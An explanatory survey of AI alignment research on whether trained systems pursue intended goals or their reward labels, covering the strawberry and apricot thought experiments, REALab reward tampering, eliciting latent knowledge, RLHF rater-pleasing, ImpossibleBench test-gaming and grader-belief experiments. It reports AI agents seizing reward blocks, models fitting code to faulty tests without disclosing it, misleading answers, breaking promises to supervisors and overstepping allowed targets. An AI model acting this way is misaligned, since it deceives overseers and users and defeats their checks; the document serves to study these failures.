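In the first approach, a neural network learns to recognise bridge-building from the AI's observations. The AI can get a positive result from the network by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. Trainers can add negative examples that show a television in front of the camera, but they can't foresee every such trick, especially if the AI keeps learning while the network stays the same.

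In the second, the AI learns a model of the world purely by trying to predict well, and a separate classifier learns which states of that model count as building a bridge. This is an improvement, since the AI might now reject a trick nobody had shown it, and for the right reason: the plan doesn't involve physically building a bridge. If the AI's understanding of physics changes, it can relearn the classifier from the original examples.

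But people labelled those examples, so another hypothesis always fits them at least as well as the intended one, namely that "building a bridge" means being one of the situations that this system's trainers recorded and labelled as bridge-building. This hypothesis fits even the mistaken labels. Negative examples can't rule it out unless the trainers labelled the same case as both positive and negative. Yudkowsky's version needs mistaken labels or experiments for the wrong concept to fit better than the intended one, whereas Demski's bad hypothesis fits equally well without either. Whether the AI then adopts it depends on what else the AI prefers, such as simplicity.

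In the third approach, people judge the hypotheses as well as the examples. One way to do this is to ask them about imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. The AI might describe a strawberry on a flat rock on an uninhabited island and ask whether this is the kind of thing its trainers want. The answer is yes under the hypothesis "a strawberry on a stand" and no under "what the trainers labelled". A yes is therefore evidence against the second hypothesis, and no button press in the room could provide such evidence.

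Demski was unsure how this should work in detail. The AI would have to explain its hypotheses in a form people can understand, which Demski calls "its own pandora's box". A commenter found it frustrating that the second approach comes so close and still offers no guarantee. The reply was that fixing such failures seems to require a different way of giving feedback, even though it feels as though one should be able to just tell the system its mistake.

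### Putting the goal into words

A language model already has a concept of a strawberry, so its user can ask for a real one rather than a convincing fake, a distinction that the button presses could not convey.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) made a much broader claim along these lines. Barnett distinguished writing a function that rates how good any outcome is from getting an AI to care about maximising that function. In his reading, MIRI's researchers had described both as hard. He argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, could already judge outcomes nearly as well as an average person, and in text that anyone could read. Developers might soon be able to ask a model about each outcome and use its answers as the function. Barnett concluded that value identification, the problem of conveying which outcomes are good, was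 easier than MIRI had suggested. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about people's values, or that MIRI had expected AIs to be unable to understand them.

Yudkowsky replied that, since 1996, he had not expected a superintelligence to struggle to predict what people approve of. He thinks the difficult step is getting a goal into the AI's preferences, and predicting human judgements accurately doesn't do that. Human wishes are complicated, so there is more to get exactly right in that step.

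Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, argued that it is not enough for an AI to answer moral questions as well as a person does, because a concept that works in everyday cases may fail when a powerful AI searches for outcomes that satisfy it. He recalled an old example of Yudkowsky's in which an AI makes something that, like the plastic strawberry, looks deceptively good to people, to test whether their approval is its real goal. Soares also guessed that being able to aim an AI at any chosen target was at least 80% of the problem, so progress on choosing the target would help only with the rest.

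In the comments on Barnett's post, one defender of MIRI's view said beliefs differ from preferences because reality "bites back" at false beliefs. An AI that is wrong about chemistry makes bad predictions, but an AI with the wrong goal can predict as well as any other. A critic answered that training can also penalise bad goals, because developers decide which behaviour to reward. Both points hold in the strawberry case. Training would quickly correct an AI that fetched tennis balls, but not one that made convincing plastic strawberries, because the correction has to come through User2.

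The dispute resumed in 2024. Barnett said that an AI need only care about a function that correctly rates outcomes, which is simpler than caring about human values directly. Yudkowsky objected that such a function has to exist physically somewhere, such as in a person pressing a button, so the AI could still learn to pursue the button press. Barnett was more optimistic about supervision, arguing that checking work tends to be easier than doing it and that people can use other AI tools to help.

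Yudkowsky and Soares have since written a book about the risks of AI. Its website, If Anyone Builds It, restates their position on a page titled *If AIs are trained on human data*. The page accepts that human data makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but says this "doesn't help much". It argues that an AI's behaviour comes from a tangle of internal mechanisms, and that having a short name for kindness does not mean the AI will pursue kindness as people understand it.

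Language models in 2026 understand instructions far better than GPT-4 did, as Barnett expected. This supports his view that people can now state a goal to an AI without spelling out every detail. It does little to settle the rest of the dispute, because Yudkowsky and Soares also expected capable AIs to understand what people mean. In the strawberry example, words make the request much less ambiguous. But developers teach models to follow requests partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly, and those ratings are labels too. A model trained this way might learn to do what its user asked, or to do what a rater will accept. These goals lead to different actions when the model knows that a strawberry is plastic and that the rater won't notice.

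## Checking what a trained system is aiming at

To find out which of these goals a model has learned, trainers need a case where pursuing the label and pursuing the referent lead to different actions, and the model can take either. An AI that has no plastic and can't reach the button will fetch a real strawberry whichever goal it has.

In the page on sensory data, Yudkowsky lists what a convincing demonstration would need. The AI must have a causal model of its surroundings and be able to learn and pursue a goal at any level of that model, including raw pixels. It must also be able to fool its senses or make fake objects. If it still pursues only the real objects, its trainers have some evidence that they trained it to pursue the right part of the causal chain.

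On the strawberry page, Yudkowsky proposes a toy model with a simulated labeller who makes predictable mistakes, as User2 does with convincing plastic fruit. The AI in the model can also press the labelling button itself. The test phase could introduce new patterns in the labeller's mistakes or new ways to reach the button, to imitate an AI whose abilities are growing.

### The apricot problem

Arbital works out a similar test in more detail for the apricot on the plate, using four quantities:

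- E is the state of the environment, made up of variables E₁ to Eₙ. E₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate and 0 when there isn't.
- S is what the AI's camera shows.
- A is the AI's action, which helps to determine the next state of the environment.
- R is the reward.

During training, the designers restrict A to a narrow range in which the AI can change only some of the variables, the rest stay at zero, and R always equals E₁. They then lift the restriction, so the AI can change the other variables too. Some values of those variables bring a reward with no apricot on the plate, and setting them is easier than fetching an apricot.

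Let E₂ be 1 when the AI is holding down the reward button, and let R be the larger of E₁ and E₂. In training E₂ is always 0, so R always equals E₁. Once the AI can reach the button, it can get R = 1 while E₁ = 0. According to Arbital, an AI trained by ordinary methods can be expected to learn to fetch apricots and then switch to holding down the button, which is easier. This reward makes no mistakes during training, unlike the simulated labeller on the strawberry page, so the example tests whether the AI still pursues the intended goal after it gains new abilities.

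Two further rules exclude trivial solutions. First, the AI has to get better at fetching apricots as its range of action grows, because an AI that stopped learning after training would go on fetching them. Second, it must become able to alter S at some point. Otherwise it might have learned to pursue a camera image that happened to be reliable.

Yudkowsky also imagines someone else tampering with the button. An AI trained not to tamper with its reward has learned how to behave itself, but may have no settled response when someone else does the tampering. He would be more hopeful that an AI that had identified the apricot as its goal would keep fetching apricots.

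### Agents that can move their own reward

Arbital describes the apricot problem as untested. DeepMind researchers later built something close to it, a simulator described in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) that grew out of earlier work on corrupted rewards in reinforcement learning. In the simulator, an agent collects apples in a three-dimensional world and receives its reward only through a pair of blocks in that world. The reward is the distance between the blocks along one axis, and the agent can pick up the blocks.

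The simulator sets the reward by placing one block at the right distance from the other block's original position. If the agent moves the block that the simulator places, the error lasts only until the next update. If it carries the other block five units in the right direction, every later reward is five too high. The researchers keep a separate count of the apples, which the agent can't change, so they can compare the reward it received with the work it did.

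One experiment compared three agents in a room containing blocks, small apples worth 1 point each, and a large apple worth 10 behind a locked door. The first agent, trained on the reward reading, ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks and carried them off. The second learned by copying demonstrated actions. It gathered apples and left the blocks alone, although it could have corrupted the demonstrations. The third received a rating for each possible action and tried to maximise the rating one step at a time. It collected apples until it came right up to a block, then picked the block up.

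The short-sighted agent is a useful case because it made no plan to seize its reward but still took it when one step was enough. But the results are close to what theory predicts, since two of the agents were maximising a number they could change themselves. The experiment is a closer match to the example of the robot at the button than to that of the plastic strawberry. The blocks were also in the room throughout, so the experiment did not test whether an agent that had learned to collect apples would change its behaviour when it first became able to move the blocks.

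Kumar and colleagues also had no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from an agent bumping into a block. They recommend comparing both the corrupted readings and the apples collected with those of a baseline agent. Researchers can do this in a simulator because they know how many apples there are. Outside a simulator, they may have to rely on what people can see, or ask the AI.

### Asking the AI what it knows

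*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2021) studies how to get an honest answer from an AI. Its example is an AI that runs a vault with a diamond inside. The AI predicts what the vault's camera would show after each of many sequences of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences protect the diamond, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera.

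To predict that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, the AI must somehow represent the theft and the tampering. The researchers therefore add a "reporter", a component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases where people know the answer and hope it will also answer truthfully in harder ones.

Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" converts what the AI believes into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that answer.

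| Case | Diamond in the vault | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the diamond is safe | yes | "yes" | "yes" |
| Training: an obvious theft | no | "no" | "no" |
| Later: a theft that people can't detect | no | "no" | "yes" |

People supply the training answers, so the training set contains only cases that people can judge. Both reporters answer all of these correctly, so their training scores are the same. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores higher because it copies those mistakes.

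One proposed remedy is to have one person operate the vault and try to fool a second person who is watching. The operator knows what happened and supplies the correct answer, so a reporter that imitates the watcher gets some cases wrong. But a reporter could instead imitate someone who checks for every trick a person might think of. It would match the operator's answers in training and still fail when the AI used a physical effect that no person understood.

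Christiano and colleagues cite the strawberry page and call the difficulty it describes "essentially the same counterexample", but their emphasis is different. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with mistaken labels and with an AI that already has a model of the labeller. Christiano and colleagues are more concerned that imitating a person may be easier to learn than translating an AI's unfamiliar way of representing the world, even if the labels are perfect and the AI had no model of people beforehand.

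They do estimate how many mistakes would be acceptable in the training data if training otherwise favoured the direct translator. If 10,000 answers were enough to train the reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be low enough. The invented set of 1,000 strawberry cases has 12 wrong labels, a rate of 120 in 10,000. But trainers might be able to find such labels automatically by looking for the few that most change the reporter's answers in cases where the translator and the simulator disagree. They could then discard or recheck them.

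Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that a public call for solutions drew 197 proposals, and that ARC awarded 32 prizes, plus 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. One proposal involved a thief who raises a false picture in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. A truthful reporter's answers would hardly change between the last visible attempt and the first invisible one, while a human simulator's would suddenly flip, so training could penalise sudden flips. ARC's counterexample was an AI that describes the world in sentences. Adding the word "not" is a small change inside such an AI but a large change in what it represents, so the truthful reporter's answers would suddenly flip too.

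A proposal fails by this standard if it breaks for any plausible AI, including ones nobody has built. That is a much harder test than working on present models. For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many different reporters and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. The Alignment Research Center later tried looking for the reason why parts of a model's output are correlated, an approach described in *Finding gliders in the game of life*. In the vault, the picture could be steady because the diamond stays put or because the camera is showing a recording, and this approach would treat those as different reasons.

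### When there may be nothing to point at

Translation also assumes that the AI's model contains something that matches the human concept. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asks what happens when it doesn't. He took the name from Demski's posts. People care about things such as trees and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. These things are variables in a person's model of the world, and an AI's model may use different variables.

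His extreme case is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and for whom merely believing that they are would not be enough. If there are no ghosts, an AI can't give the person what they want, and it isn't clear what it should do instead. It could adopt the person's model of the world, but then it would predict badly. If it keeps its own model, what the person values may be undefined in that model.

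Wentworth thinks many concepts match something in the world. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien could notice that studying one tree helps to predict others. Strawberries presumably form such a pattern too, so the strawberry example avoids most of the difficulty. The difficulty matters more for goals like "make people happy", where trainers may not be able to build a fair test because they can't say which outcomes contain what the label refers to.

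### Pleasing the rater

Experiments on language models have the more modest aim of finding behaviour that earns a good label without producing the result the label was meant to reward. The equivalent of the plastic strawberry is an answer that pleases a rater but misleads the reader.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that score well on human preferences. After training, more than 80% of its answers received the top rating of 5, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On marketplace tasks, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

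So training made the answers more satisfying but less reliable, as one would expect if the label had replaced what it was meant to indicate. This is weaker evidence about what the model was trying to do, because on Turner's account, training could have strengthened confident phrases that earned high ratings without the model representing the rater. To separate the two explanations, one would have to change what the rater likes, tell the model, and see whether its answers changed to match.

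### Passing the tests instead of doing the task

Programming offers cleaner cases, because researchers can write down both the task, as a specification of what the program should do, and the check, as automated tests of whether it counts as finished. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made the two conflict. In some tasks they changed the expected result of one test so that it contradicted the specification. In others they added a test that contradicted an existing one. The instructions gave priority to the specification, so a model could pass the tests only by violating the specification.

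GPT-5, the strongest model tested, attempted tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software. It passed 76% of those with one altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On shorter programming problems from LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one altered test.

How often the models cheated depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under looser instructions to 1% when the instructions told it to stop and explain any flawed test. o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, letting the model stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

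A few sentences of instruction should not have made this much difference if GPT-5 had been aiming only to pass the tests. Part of the behaviour seems to come from how a model interprets the request, since many programmers who ask for code do want the tests to pass. The cases that remain under the strictest instructions are harder to explain this way, because those instructions leave little doubt about what the user wants.

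*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) repeated the LiveCodeBench test on newer Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). The rate did not rise or fall steadily with the strength of the model. The study is small, and its instructions and tools differed from those behind the main 2025 figures, so the results don't show a trend over time.

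Ghosh also asked the models for a final report after 55 such passes. In all 55 reports, the models admitted that the program passed only because they had fitted it to the faulty test. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned this in none of their 52 cases, mostly because they wrote no visible text. A person reading the code could have found the same thing, so a direct translator and a human simulator would both have given this answer. The result is therefore little evidence that asking works for questions people can't check.

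Other studies compare a model's results on tests it can see with its results on hidden tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents visible tests of separate features and withheld tests that combined those features. The leading agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The agents may have aimed at the visible tests, or they may have tried to build the whole program and made mistakes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that failing hidden tests is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, which is scoring well on the measure without doing the intended task. It therefore counts only confirmed cases.

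*Countdown-Code* also tested whether the habit spreads. Models that had learned to cheat in one artificial setting also cheated more on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were confirmed cheats. A model that had only memorised one trick would be unlikely to do this, so the training seems to have taught something more general, perhaps a goal of passing tests or a broader readiness to take shortcuts.

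Newer models can also do much better on a particular test. In September 2026, OpenAI reported results from an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The evaluation measures overstepping rather than passing faulty tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that the result should be considered alongside evidence that the model may recognise evaluations.

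### Changing what the model believes about its grader

An experiment by Højmark and colleagues comes closer to testing the goal itself. In the strawberry example, the equivalent would be to convince one copy of the AI that User2 now presses the button for tennis balls, while the people who want the fruit still want strawberries. If the AI starts fetching tennis balls, it was pursuing the button press.

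The researchers trained two copies of a language model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the automated grader that scores the model rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

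They applied this to versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so it may already have been acting as though the grader rewarded finishing.

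The documents had to describe both parties' preferences for the method to work. In a preliminary version they described only one party's preference, and the models assumed that the others would agree, so a model that wrote code in the grader's favourite style might have been trying to please its users instead. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

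The researchers put the beliefs into training documents rather than instructions because a capable model may recognise a stated conflict as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict as a test and chose the style users preferred. Training on documents makes this less likely but can have side effects. Both sets of documents made the early version of o3 break its promise less often than it had before the training, perhaps because so much of their text was about honesty.

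The model's behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader, so these results are stronger evidence of a learned goal than a high rate of passing faulty tests. They are also evidence that strengthened habits alone don't explain this model's behaviour. They don't show whether the model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, or how it would behave after safety training. Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training would reliably remove the tendency, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader wants can earn the same reward as one that shares its developers' goals.
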